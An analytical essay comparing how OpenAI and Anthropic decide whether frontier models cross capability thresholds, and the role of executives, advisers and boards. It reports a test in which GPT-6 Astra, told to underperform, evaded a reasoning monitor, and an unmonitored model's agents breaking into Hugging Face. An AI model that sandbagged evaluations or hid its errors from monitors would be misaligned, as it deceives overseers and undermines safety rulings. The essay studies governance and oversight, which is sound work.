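OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November 2026, suggests that the company may be moving towards less regular review by its advisers. It states that OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. The sentence concerns whether protections are sufficient during research, internal use and public release, so it isn't a new rule for capability thresholds. But it is looser than the 2025 procedure, under which the group reviewed the reports for every deployment within the framework's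 scope. If OpenAI handled threshold rulings in the same way, the advisers might see only the cases that executives chose to bring them. Executives might still bring the hardest cases, because they would want support for them. The more worrying cases are those in which executives feel sure but are wrong, since they would have less reason to consult the group.

The table compares the main procedures at the two companies.

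| Procedure | Who determines | Who advises | Who else is told | Who can reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal teams and outside experts, often after the ruling | Board and trust, before deployment | Nobody expressly |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Staff experts | Board and trust | Nobody expressly |
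| OpenAI, first framework (December 2023) | Leadership | Preparedness team and Safety Advisory Group | Board | Board, by veto |
| OpenAI, second framework (April 2025) | Chief executive or a designated person | Safety Advisory Group | Board's Safety and Security Committee | Board |

Anthropic requires two people to take part in the decision, and OpenAI requires only one. But OpenAI expressly allows its board to reverse the decision.

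### Why executives might be the right people

Executives can question the testers in person and order another test the same day. This matters because a low score on a dangerous task may mean that the model lacks the skill, or that the testers didn't try hard enough to bring it out. OpenAI treats the result of any single attempt as a lower bound on what a model can do. Whoever rules on the result needs to know how much time the testers had, which tools they gave the model and whether they saw anything odd.

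This advantage is easy to exaggerate. Like a director, a chief executive doesn't run the tests and works mainly from a report written by staff. People close to a model can also misjudge its abilities. According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the company wasn't monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. Closeness to the evidence should prevent this kind of mistake, although this one wasn't made in a formal threshold ruling.

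Executives are also available every day. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers every frontier model it plans to release, major new agents that only its own staff use, important changes in how it offers an existing model, and minor updates with unexpectedly large gains. With three fields and two thresholds in each, a single model can raise six questions. If a board met every three months and took up these questions only then, the average question would wait about six weeks, which is longer than Anthropic allows for testing and ruling combined. Special meetings would shorten the wait, but the board would need to hold a great many.

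In August 2026, OpenAI showed how quickly executives can act. On 7 August, it determined that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities, and from that day it required live monitoring whenever Astra ran with access to tools. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that staff are expected to pause the affected work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a serious security violation is false. It also reports that the monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said staff could not continue their workloads until the training runs met the new requirements.

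All of these examples involve switching protections on. They don't show that executives need to be able to clear a model quickly, and speed matters much less in that case if the safeguards stay on until the decision is made.

Accountability is another reason to let executives decide. When one or two people make a ruling, the board knows whom to question and whom to dismiss, whereas members of a large committee can blame each other. But the public benefits only if it learns who decided. OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results and the reasoning behind a deployment, and Anthropic, in version 2.2, promises summaries of its reports. Neither company promises to name who made a particular ruling. At OpenAI that person may be the chief executive's delegate, whom outsiders may never have heard of.

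### The Responsible Scaling Officer's position

Anthropic's best answer to worries about a biased chief executive is that a second person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, takes part in every determination. The officer's job is to reduce catastrophic risk, but how much this helps depends on whether the officer can say no. Version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy describes the officer only as "a designated member of staff". It sets no rank, reporting line or fixed term, and gives the officer no protection from dismissal. It also doesn't bar a co-founder from the post or limit how many shares the officer may own.

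Whoever holds the post is likely to have some weakness. A co-founder has the standing to defy the chief executive and may be hard to remove, but probably owns a lot of stock. A more junior employee may own little stock, but would be deciding alongside someone who could end their career at the company.

An officer who owns company stock can lose a lot of money by declaring that a model has crossed a threshold. In 2026, Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $965 billion, which would make a 0.1% stake worth $965 million. If a declaration delayed a product and cut the company's value by 1%, an officer with that stake would lose $9.65 million. A catastrophe that ruined the company would also wipe out the shares, so stock gives an officer some reason for caution. But the officer can't lose more than the shares are worth, which may be a tiny fraction of the harm.

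Besides sharing in determinations, the officer proposes changes to the policy, reviews major contracts, oversees the money and staff used to carry the policy out, and decides how to interpret it. If the wording is ambiguous, Anthropic follows the judgement of the officer or the chief executive and tries to clarify the text in the next version. The two people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold may therefore also have to decide what the threshold means.

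Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, staff can anonymously report suspected breaches to the officer. Complaints about the officer go instead to one or more directors. The policy has no such alternative for complaints about the chief executive, even though the chief executive and the officer make the determination together. In early 2026 Anthropic expanded its reporting channels and added a way for employees to ask informally about possible violations, which may have reduced this problem.

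Several rules limit what the officer and chief executive could conceal. The officer must promptly tell the board about any breach that poses a material risk. Ordinary staff can read summaries of the capability and safeguards reports, and a smaller group sees versions with few redactions. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. The reviewer would notice a missing report but doesn't assess whether a ruling was correct.

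Anthropic's account of its first year under the policy gives some idea of how well self-policing works. In October 2024 Anthropic listed four shortfalls:

- Its latest round of tests was three days late.
- It had replaced its specified test of autonomy with one it thought better, although an ambiguity in the policy could be read as requiring a change to the text first.
- Some tests left out basic ways of improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers.
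- In one field, staff hadn't designed the tests to establish the sixfold safety margin.

The third shortfall matters most, because a test that doesn't bring out a model's full ability makes clearing the model look safer than it is. Anthropic judged this risk to be low and the danger from all four shortfalls to be minimal. It deserves credit for publishing the list, which outsiders could hardly have compiled. Its remedies are less reassuring. It started tracking the gaps in its testing, but it also doubled the interval between tests and dropped the fixed margin because it found it couldn't measure one with confidence. Both changes may have been right, but the officer and chief executive who answer for missed requirements also propose what replaces those requirements, and the board then has to judge whether a rule was unworkable or merely inconvenient.

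### Who chooses OpenAI's advisers

The Safety Advisory Group could in principle do at OpenAI what the Responsible Scaling Officer does at Anthropic. It brings several kinds of expertise to the evidence, and OpenAI keeps a record of its decisions and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, subject to limits on highly sensitive information. There would therefore be a record if the chief executive rejected a clear warning.

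But the chief executive, or the chief executive's delegate, appoints the group's members and its chair. Members serve for one year, after which leadership may reappoint them, so they need the approval of the person they advise every year to stay on. OpenAI says the short terms are meant to bring in fresh perspectives while keeping some experienced members. They may well do that, but they also let leadership remove an awkward adviser by not reappointing them.

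The chair makes any final decision the group needs. If four of five members think a model has crossed a threshold and the chair disagrees, the framework appears to let the chair's view become the group's recommendation. The framework does not require the recommendation to include a dissent, so a chief executive or director who reads only the recommendation might think the group was confident when it was divided.

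A chief executive can end up with agreeable advisers without having bad motives, because people tend to respect the judgement of those who weigh risks as they do. Suppose a chief executive will clear a model if the chance that it has crossed the threshold is below 33%, and appoints advisers with much the same cut-off. The advisers may improve the estimate of that chance by spotting a flawed test or a missing experiment. But if the estimate comes out at 15%, they will recommend clearing the model, just as the chief executive would have done alone. Their agreement is evidence that the estimate is sound, but not that 33% is a reasonable cut-off.

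### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

Any determination also depends on the staff who gather the evidence. In August 2026, OpenAI and the Financial Times gave conflicting accounts of what had happened to some of those staff at OpenAI. The newspaper reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks, and that nobody appeared to have lost a job. According to the article, the company's reason was that it wanted to streamline before selling shares to the public.

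An OpenAI spokesperson denied the central claim, saying "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" and that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin added the denial to the top of the article the next day and acknowledged that she should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. She also noted that the Financial Times hadn't withdrawn its report.

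The two accounts overlap more than the headlines suggest. Both have senior people responsible for separate subjects, but they differ over whether those people still form a team. The history of the Head of Preparedness post doesn't resolve the disagreement. OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic for that post in February, as The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* reported, and in May the company's governance framework still listed it among the posts whose holders could propose changes. The spokesperson's statement, as Constantin quotes it, mentions only Jain.

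For threshold rulings, whether somebody looks at all the risks together matters more than what OpenAI calls the arrangement, because some of the most serious dangers span several subjects. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI warns that a model with strong hacking skills and the ability to act alone for long periods might evade the company's monitoring and so undermine its ability to track every other risk. A cyber specialist and a specialist in self-improvement could each find a model tolerable and miss what it could do with both abilities. By OpenAI's account, Jain is in a position to see all the risks together, whereas Constantin concluded in the original article that no single team was.

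Neither account shows that the reorganisation changed a ruling, but the reorganisation does show how much influence executives have before a ruling begins. OpenAI's framework makes the chief executive or a delegate responsible for providing the resources to carry it out, and Anthropic's policy gives the Responsible Scaling Officer a similar duty. Executives can decide how many people look for evidence that a model has crossed a threshold, and whom those people report to, without ever overruling an adviser or altering a report.

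## What the recorded decisions show

Anthropic and OpenAI have published enough about a few threshold decisions to show how they treat doubtful evidence, but much less about who made each decision.

| Model | Announced | Threshold | Ruling | Decider, in the company's words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Biological and similar weapons | Precautionary | "Responsible Scaling Officer and CEO" |
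| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | High, biology and chemistry | Precautionary | "We" |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | High, cybersecurity | Precautionary | "We" |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Entry-level AI research | Clearance | "Our determination" |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August 2026 | Critical, cybersecurity | Precautionary | "Us" |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 September 2026 | Critical, cybersecurity | Crossed | "We" |

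### Claude Opus 4 and the switch to ASL-3

Anthropic decided to use its stricter ASL-3 safeguards before it had a model that might need them. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the weapons threshold not to need them but had improved on some related tasks. After releasing that model, Anthropic resolved to apply the safeguards to its next frontier model even if it hadn't yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted them ready before they were required, and it expected to need practice in running them.

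The test results for that next model, Opus 4, were ambiguous. In the most direct test, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, and those who could also use Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) reports this as a 2.53-fold improvement. According to Anthropic's analysis, a factor of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable, while 5 or more would add significant risk. A rule that applied the 2.8 cutoff automatically would have cleared the model, but Anthropic judged the result too close to the line to rule out that the model had crossed the threshold.

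That was a reasonable way to read a small trial. Anthropic reports a margin of 13 percentage points either side of each average. If the reported average with the model was right, the factor was 5.3, above the upper mark, if the true average without the model was 12%, and 1.7 if it was 38%.

Results from other tests were mixed. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one long virology task, above the 0.8 that Anthropic treated as a sign that a model had crossed the threshold. It scored 0.72 on another, within the range that called for further evaluation. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, compared with 18 for an older model and 27 for the level that would raise concern, but Anthropic thought the human grading was unreliable. Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte, a consultancy, found that the model substantially increased risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but it also made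 errors that would have stopped many attackers.

Anthropic gives an unusually detailed account of how it made this decision. Its Frontier Red Team tested the model and wrote the capabilities report, and a separate internal team, Alignment Stress Testing, wrote a critique of it. Both documents went to the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive, who "made the ultimate determination". They chose ASL-3 as a provisional measure, which Anthropic could withdraw if more testing showed that the model was below the threshold. Anthropic doesn't say how long they deliberated. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust also received the capabilities report, and Anthropic says they oversaw the process, but it doesn't mention any question or objection from either body.

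At the same time, Anthropic cleared a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4. Its scores on the two virology tasks were 0.55 and 0.635, both in the band that called for further evaluation. In the planning trial it improved scores by a factor of 1.70, but the trial used an earlier version that was probably less capable than the released one. Anthropic planned more analysis and didn't expect it to change the decision. The clearance was plausible, since Deloitte's testers found Sonnet 4 much like its predecessor. Still, both models had results that were neither clearly safe nor clearly dangerous, and Anthropic had to use judgement to decide that one was too close to the threshold and the other wasn't.

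ASL-3 was demanding enough to make the choice a real one. Anthropic lists more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights, which would make stealing such a large file slow and conspicuous. But on 14 May, just before executives made a declaration, the company made the standard easier to meet, whatever its motive. It amended its policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. Anthropic notes that the policy had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised, and it calls the revision minor.

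### OpenAI's precautionary rulings on biology and cybersecurity

In June 2025, OpenAI warned that its models were approaching the High threshold for biology and described the safeguards it was preparing. A month later it released ChatGPT agent, which can operate a computer to carry out tasks, and treated it as High in biology and chemistry. A model reaches that threshold if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, and that it was acting as a precaution.

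More than a year later, OpenAI was still ruling on the same threshold as a precaution. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four tests of whether a model can help with practical laboratory problems. Astra passed the indicative mark on three of them. Its raw score on one of those three was 63%, below the mark of 80%. OpenAI raised that score to 90% by counting every refusal as a correct answer, because a model trained to refuse dangerous questions may know the answers. OpenAI suspects that two of the tests have become too easy to be informative, and it says that laboratory studies may change its conclusion.

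A precautionary determination can therefore last indefinitely. That is good for safety if the safeguards work, but it leaves open whether the model has crossed the threshold. Once the safeguards are running, a company may see little reason to pay for a long laboratory study that could only confirm that it needs them.

OpenAI took a similar approach to cybersecurity. Before it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, it announced that it was planning and testing as though each new model could reach the High threshold. A model reaches High if it can develop working attacks that exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, although it again said it lacked definitive evidence, this time that the model could automate a cyberattack from start to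 finish.

A dispute followed over what the ruling required. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's law on frontier AI by releasing the model without the protections against misaligned behaviour that its framework requires at that level. OpenAI denied this, arguing that the wording was ambiguous and that the extra protections were necessary only for a model that could also act alone for long periods, which it didn't believe GPT-5.3-Codex could do. Whichever reading is better, the safeguards depended on a second judgement, about autonomy, for which OpenAI's framework has no separate threshold. A board that ruled only on the cyber threshold would have left that judgement to executives.

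### Clearing Claude Opus 4.6

Days after that launch, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, the threshold for fully automating entry-level AI research. Part of the evidence was a survey of 16 employees, none of whom in the end thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools.

These employees know what a junior researcher does all day, which no standard test measures. But there were only 16 of them, and even if they were a random sample of a much larger staff, getting no yes answers would be consistent with up to about 17% of the staff believing the answer was yes. They also worked for the company that would bear the consequences of a yes, and probably owned some of it. Outsiders can see only the total and can't question the employees about their answers.

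In May 2025, Anthropic couldn't confidently rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and it made a precautionary determination. In February 2026, it issued a clearance while saying that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming increasingly difficult. Difficult doesn't mean impossible, so the two statements aren't equivalent. But the policy then in force put the burden of proof on whoever wanted a clearance, which makes the acknowledged difficulty uncomfortable.

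A declaration would also have added fairly little work, since the sabotage report that Anthropic had already promised covered similar ground to the document that a crossing would have required. That is a reason to declare, but the report can also support clearing the model, because it reduced the danger of doing so wrongly. Anthropic may have had another reason to avoid declaring, such as how it would look to announce that AI could do the job of a junior researcher, though nothing it published suggests this.

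Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Version 3.0 tested for the overall pace of AI progress instead of a model's ability to do a junior researcher's job, so nobody had to apply the old test to the next, more capable model. The timing doesn't show that the company changed the test to avoid an awkward ruling.

A board or trust would first have needed a probability to reach the opposite ruling on Opus 4.6. If staff had put the chance of a crossing at 15%, a director with the earlier cut-off of 4.8% could have declared the threshold crossed without more technical knowledge. Without a figure, the directors would have needed more of the evidence: the individual survey answers with reasons, the tasks the model failed, how hard staff had tried to help it succeed, and any criticism from the team that reviews such reports. They would also have needed to know whether the sabotage report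 left out anything that a declaration would have required.

Some of the information directors needed was public. A strict director could have read Anthropic's admission that it was difficult to rule out a crossing and concluded that the company had not met its burden of proof. But that director would have had no power to object before the ruling took effect.

### GPT-6 Astra, from doubt to designation

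OpenAI ruled on Astra in two stages, 25 days apart. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reports that the company had run internal evaluations "over the past few days" and concluded "last night" that it couldn't rule out the Critical level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* noted that the finding was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical.

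A model can meet the Critical threshold in either of two ways:

- It can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

The threshold doesn't specify a test score, and the most impressive score turned out to be poor evidence. Astra got 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that some of the answers were in its training data. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one it recalled from training. OpenAI then built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did far better than its predecessor,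 GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported before.

OpenAI's own experts supplied stronger evidence. They had Astra look for ways to attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, with no guidance about where to look. After 29 hours it had a working attack on the browser. The experts then realised that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. In the operating system task, Astra took control within 12 hours.

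An outside firm, Irregular, got more mixed results. In its tests on real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

On 1 September OpenAI declared that Astra had crossed the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the model can find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems". That is looser than the threshold's formal wording, which refers to "all severity levels" and "critical systems". One browser and one operating system are important targets, but counting them as "many" systems takes some interpretation. The interpretation was cautious, and by then it probably made little difference to safety, because OpenAI had begun to strengthen its safeguards when it first couldn't rule out a crossing.

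OpenAI does not say who decided at either stage. The system card mentions a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group and a determination by OpenAI's leadership, but these concern whether the safeguards were good enough for release. Readers have to infer from the 2025 framework that the chief executive or a delegate made the capability ruling.

To clear Astra in August, a board would have needed a reason to think the model couldn't defeat hardened targets. Irregular's result, which showed only failures, was the best evidence for that. To weigh it, the directors would have had to know why OpenAI's experts succeeded with the same model. The two groups may have defined "hardened" differently or given Astra different resources. OpenAI's experts gave it the targets' source code, its highest reasoning setting and up to 64 subordinate agents. A director who saw only Irregular's summary could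 have wrongly cleared the model in good faith.

To designate Astra sooner, a board would have needed the expert trials sooner. The successful runs took about 53 hours in total, although preparing and checking them must have taken longer. Directors could have asked for those trials at once, but only if they knew that such trials were possible and more informative than the benchmark. They would also have needed to avoid acting on the first report. After 29 hours, someone could have told them that Astra had broken into a hardened browser, but that browser was missing protections, and the claim became true only after the experts noticed this and repeated the test.

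### Declaring a crossing at the company's own expense

Executives have not cleared every model that the evidence allowed them to clear. They did not clear Opus 4, although the result of its planning trial would have allowed it, and they announced doubts about Astra after only a few days of testing. As a result, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says a significant number of Astra's training and evaluation jobs were still paused on 18 August. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might slow or stop customers' work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

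So the record counts against a crude theory of bias, but less against a milder one, because much of the cost didn't depend on the ruling. Anthropic had decided to build its ASL-3 safeguards before it tested the finished Opus 4, and had done much of the work by the time its executives ruled. In the earlier example, executives who count a tenth of the harm have a cut-off of 1/(1 + 2), or 33%. If the company has already spent nine-tenths of the cost of declaring, only 0.1 remains, and the same executives' cut-off falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 2), or 4.8%, the same as for someone who counts all of the harm and faces the full cost. Early preparation can therefore make biased executives behave like unbiased ones, for as long as the preparation continues.

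OpenAI would have had much of the expense with Astra whatever it decided about the threshold. It paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and it wanted better security anyway. The break-in also made the danger more vivid and would have made another incident more embarrassing. Executives who rule cautiously three or four weeks after a public failure may be less cautious when there hasn't been a recent one.

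A declaration can even have commercial value, because calling a model the first to reach Critical signals to customers that it is extremely capable. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, two days after the designation, with access for paying ChatGPT users to follow within days. OpenAI held back the strongest cyber functions but still released the model. Executives would face a harder test if a threshold required them to shelve a model, and none of these rulings had that result.

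Neither company attaches a probability to its published rulings, so readers also can't tell how much doubt the executives will tolerate. If Anthropic's executives thought there was a 40% chance that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold and a 2% chance that Opus 4.6 had, they would have declared the first and cleared the second with either a cut-off of 4.8%, which counts all of the harm, or one of 33%, which counts a tenth of it. If they had instead put the chance for Opus 4 at 10%, the declaration would be strong evidence of caution, because only the lower cut-off would have led to it. A board and the public would learn more about the deciders from one published probability for each ruling than from several pages of test scores.

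### Why clearances are harder to trust

It is easier to check that a model can do something than that it can't. If Astra breaks into a browser, experts can examine the attack and repeat it. If it fails, that may only mean the testers didn't find the right tools or instructions.

A model might also fail on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate errors. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The test shows that Astra can underperform covertly when told to, but not whether it tends to do so on its own. OpenAI concludes that if Astra did try this, the company probably couldn't catch it reliably.

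This weakness affects rulings that a model is below a threshold far more than rulings that it has crossed one, since a model can hide an ability but can't exploit a flaw without the skill to do so. It applies to OpenAI's ruling that Astra was below the High threshold for AI self-improvement, which relied on the same round of evidence-gathering as the Critical designation. Astra had fixed about 78% of a set of real faults in OpenAI's research experiments that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to resolve. OpenAI says this is below its indicative mark for High, and that success in small training tasks doesn't show that a model can run the largest ones. Both points may be right, but readers still have to trust the company's judgement about how much research skill counts as High, and its assumption that Astra performed as well as it could.

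A wrong clearance also leaves little trace. If a company clears ten models, each with an independent 10% chance of being over a threshold, there is a 65% chance that at least one is over. There may be no visible sign of this, because most users don't want to build a weapon, and a model that could automate research might just make its owner's staff more productive. A catalogue of rulings includes the crossings that executives declared but not those they missed, so it can't provide an error rate.

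The Hugging Face break-in is the nearest thing to a warning sign. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had designated no earlier model as Critical, so a model without that designation had helped carry out a successful attack on a real company. This doesn't prove that OpenAI missed a crossing, because the threshold concerns hardened targets and Hugging Face's systems may not have qualified. OpenAI also believes, based on later tests, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack, which suggests that the larger failure was running the model without them. But the attack showed OpenAI that its own assessment had underestimated some of the model's abilities. A company could find such errors more safely by using newer methods to retest every cleared model it still runs.

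## What a board can add, and what it lacks

A board can decide for itself whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, approve the executives' decision before it takes effect, reverse it, or review it afterwards. These roles differ most when directors are busy, unsure or absent, because the board's role determines what happens if it doesn't act.

| Board's role | When the ruling takes effect | If the board does nothing |
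|---|---|---|
| Deciding | When the board votes | There is no ruling |
| Approving | When the board accepts the executives' proposal | The proposal waits |
| Reversing | When the executives make it | The ruling stands |
| Reviewing afterwards | When the executives make it | The ruling stands, and the executives hear no criticism |

Suppose executives wrongly clear ten models, and directors understand the evidence well enough to spot the mistake in two cases. A board that can only reverse clearances corrects those two. A board that must approve each clearance also stops only two if it signs whatever it doesn't understand. If it refuses to sign until it is convinced, it stops all ten, but it also delays every sound clearance it hasn't had time to study. A right to approve is therefore more useful than a right to reverse only if directors are willing to delay models.

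### How OpenAI's board got its powers

OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, let the board reverse leadership's decisions. The board had dismissed and then reinstated the chief executive, Sam Altman, a month earlier, so most of the directors who received this power had only just joined.

In May 2024 OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee. The members were four directors, including Altman, and five of the company's technical leaders, including the head of preparedness and the chief scientist (OpenAI, 2024). Six of the nine therefore worked for OpenAI. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. It had plenty of expertise, but its members were largely reviewing their own work.

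Four months later OpenAI rebuilt the committee with only outside directors. *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) lists its members as Zico Kolter, the chair, who runs Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Company leaders brief the committee on safety evaluations before major releases. Together with the full board, the committee can delay a release until the company has dealt with its concerns.

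The committee also talks regularly to staff from the safety and security teams. That is valuable because a strict board with another source of information suffers less from a chief executive's silence. It would be more valuable if those staff could speak without their managers in the room.

Delaying a release keeps a model from the public, but the company still hasn't determined that the model crossed a threshold, so the delay needn't trigger the safeguards that apply inside the company. Under the decision-making appendix of OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the committee can review decisions and demand reports, but the board keeps the power to reverse a decision or order a different course.

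### The conditions of the 2025 restructuring

OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose board controlled the business. According to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, Altman's removal and return prompted the company to try to change this arrangement. It first proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight of the business. After the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened, it agreed to turn the business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would still control.

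The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the commitments that the state obtained in return for not objecting. Four of them bear on capability thresholds:

- The Safety and Security Committee stays with the nonprofit. It can require safeguards, and even halt a release, where the company's own thresholds would allow the release to go ahead.
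- The committee's chair can't be a director of the business, but can attend all its board meetings and receives everything its directors regularly receive.
- On safety and security, directors of the business may consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests.
- Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the chair, must not sit on the board of the business.

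A board's power to halt the release of a model ruled below the threshold could matter more than its power to reverse the ruling. Directors who distrust the ruling can accept it and order the safeguards anyway, without having to prove that the model has crossed the threshold or argue about how many hardened systems count as "many".

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) says that a contract between the nonprofit and the business will give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, in line with existing practice. "Effective" could mean that the company must obtain consent first, or only that the committee can stop an action by objecting. If the committee does nothing, the company can release a model under the second reading but not the first.

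The mission-only rule should make a conscientious director very cautious. In the earlier example, a needless declaration causes a loss of 1 and a missed crossing causes a loss of 20. Suppose stockholders bear 0.7 of the loss from a needless declaration, and people who would have benefited from the model bear the other 0.3. A director who ignores stockholders' losses has a cut-off of 0.3/(0.3 + 20), or 1.5%, compared with 4.8% for someone who counts everybody's losses. But OpenAI needs money to pursue its mission, so a director could argue that lost revenue harms the mission too, and count most of the 0.7 after all.

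Public officials can defend this arrangement if the company tries to weaken it. OpenAI must give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, and a San Francisco court would hear disputes over the agreement. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, and her office takes OpenAI's beneficiaries to be "all of humanity". But neither state required OpenAI to report each threshold ruling, so the officials may not learn of a doubtful one.

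There is also little separation between the two boards. Everyone on the nonprofit's board may sit on both, except the two directors who must stay off the board of the business. Those who sit on both must take annual training on their duties to each, which the company's own compliance officer helps provide.

Another weakness is the emphasis on releases. The model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, and a Critical threshold requires safeguards during development. The committee's remit covers development as well as deployment, so the committee could probably demand safeguards for internal use. But it may hear about an internal model too late if the company briefs it mainly before major releases.

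### Whether the board has ever reversed a ruling

None of the public OpenAI rulings described earlier is presented as the board overruling executives. This is weak evidence about how often the board has intervened, because directors can send a proposal back in private, and executives who expect a refusal may add safeguards before they ask for approval.

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, calls the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he sees no evidence that it has ever imposed its values on the business (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Altman's dismissal counts against this view, since the nonprofit's board did act against the head of the business. But he was back within days, which partly supports Weissman's view.

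OpenAI could answer the criticism fairly easily by publishing how many threshold rulings the committee reviewed each year and how many changed as a result. This would reveal nothing about the models. If the committee reviewed forty rulings and changed none, readers might disagree about why, but they would know that the reviews had taken place.

### What directors knew about OpenAI's releases

Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, has given the best-known account of how little a board can know. On a TED podcast in May 2024, she said the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. She also said Altman had several times given directors inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes, so they could not judge how well those processes worked.

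*The Optimist* (2025), Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, reports that in late 2022 he told the board that a safety body shared by OpenAI and Microsoft had approved three new features of GPT-4. Toner asked for the evidence and found that the body had approved only one.

Bret Taylor, who became chair after Altman's return, responded to Toner's interview by saying he was disappointed that she kept revisiting these issues. He cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had concluded that the old board did not dismiss Altman over product safety or the pace of development. He added that more than 95% of employees had asked for Altman's reinstatement.

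Taylor's reply concerns why the board dismissed Altman and whether the staff supported him, and doesn't contradict Toner's claims about what directors had been told. The ChatGPT episode has a fairly innocent explanation, though. The company expected a modest research preview, built on a type of model that was already available, and executives may not have thought the board needed to be involved. The release probably didn't need a threshold ruling either.

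The story about the approvals is more troubling because it concerns a plain, written fact that Toner could check without knowing much about GPT-4. But she had to ask, and about enough of the features. If she had checked only one of the three at random, she would have had a one-in-three chance of picking the one that had really been approved and finding nothing wrong.

Today's directors have better tools, because OpenAI keeps records of the Safety Advisory Group's work and the board's committee can demand information from leadership. For a threshold ruling, directors should routinely receive those records, including the advisers' disagreements. If they get only a summary from the chief executive, they can find a problem only if they already suspect one.

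### What November 2023 showed about a board's power

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He was chief executive again within five days. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* attributes the reversal to pressure from Microsoft (OpenAI's main investor), venture capitalists, and employees who held valuable equity. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that most of the directors who had removed Altman then left the board.

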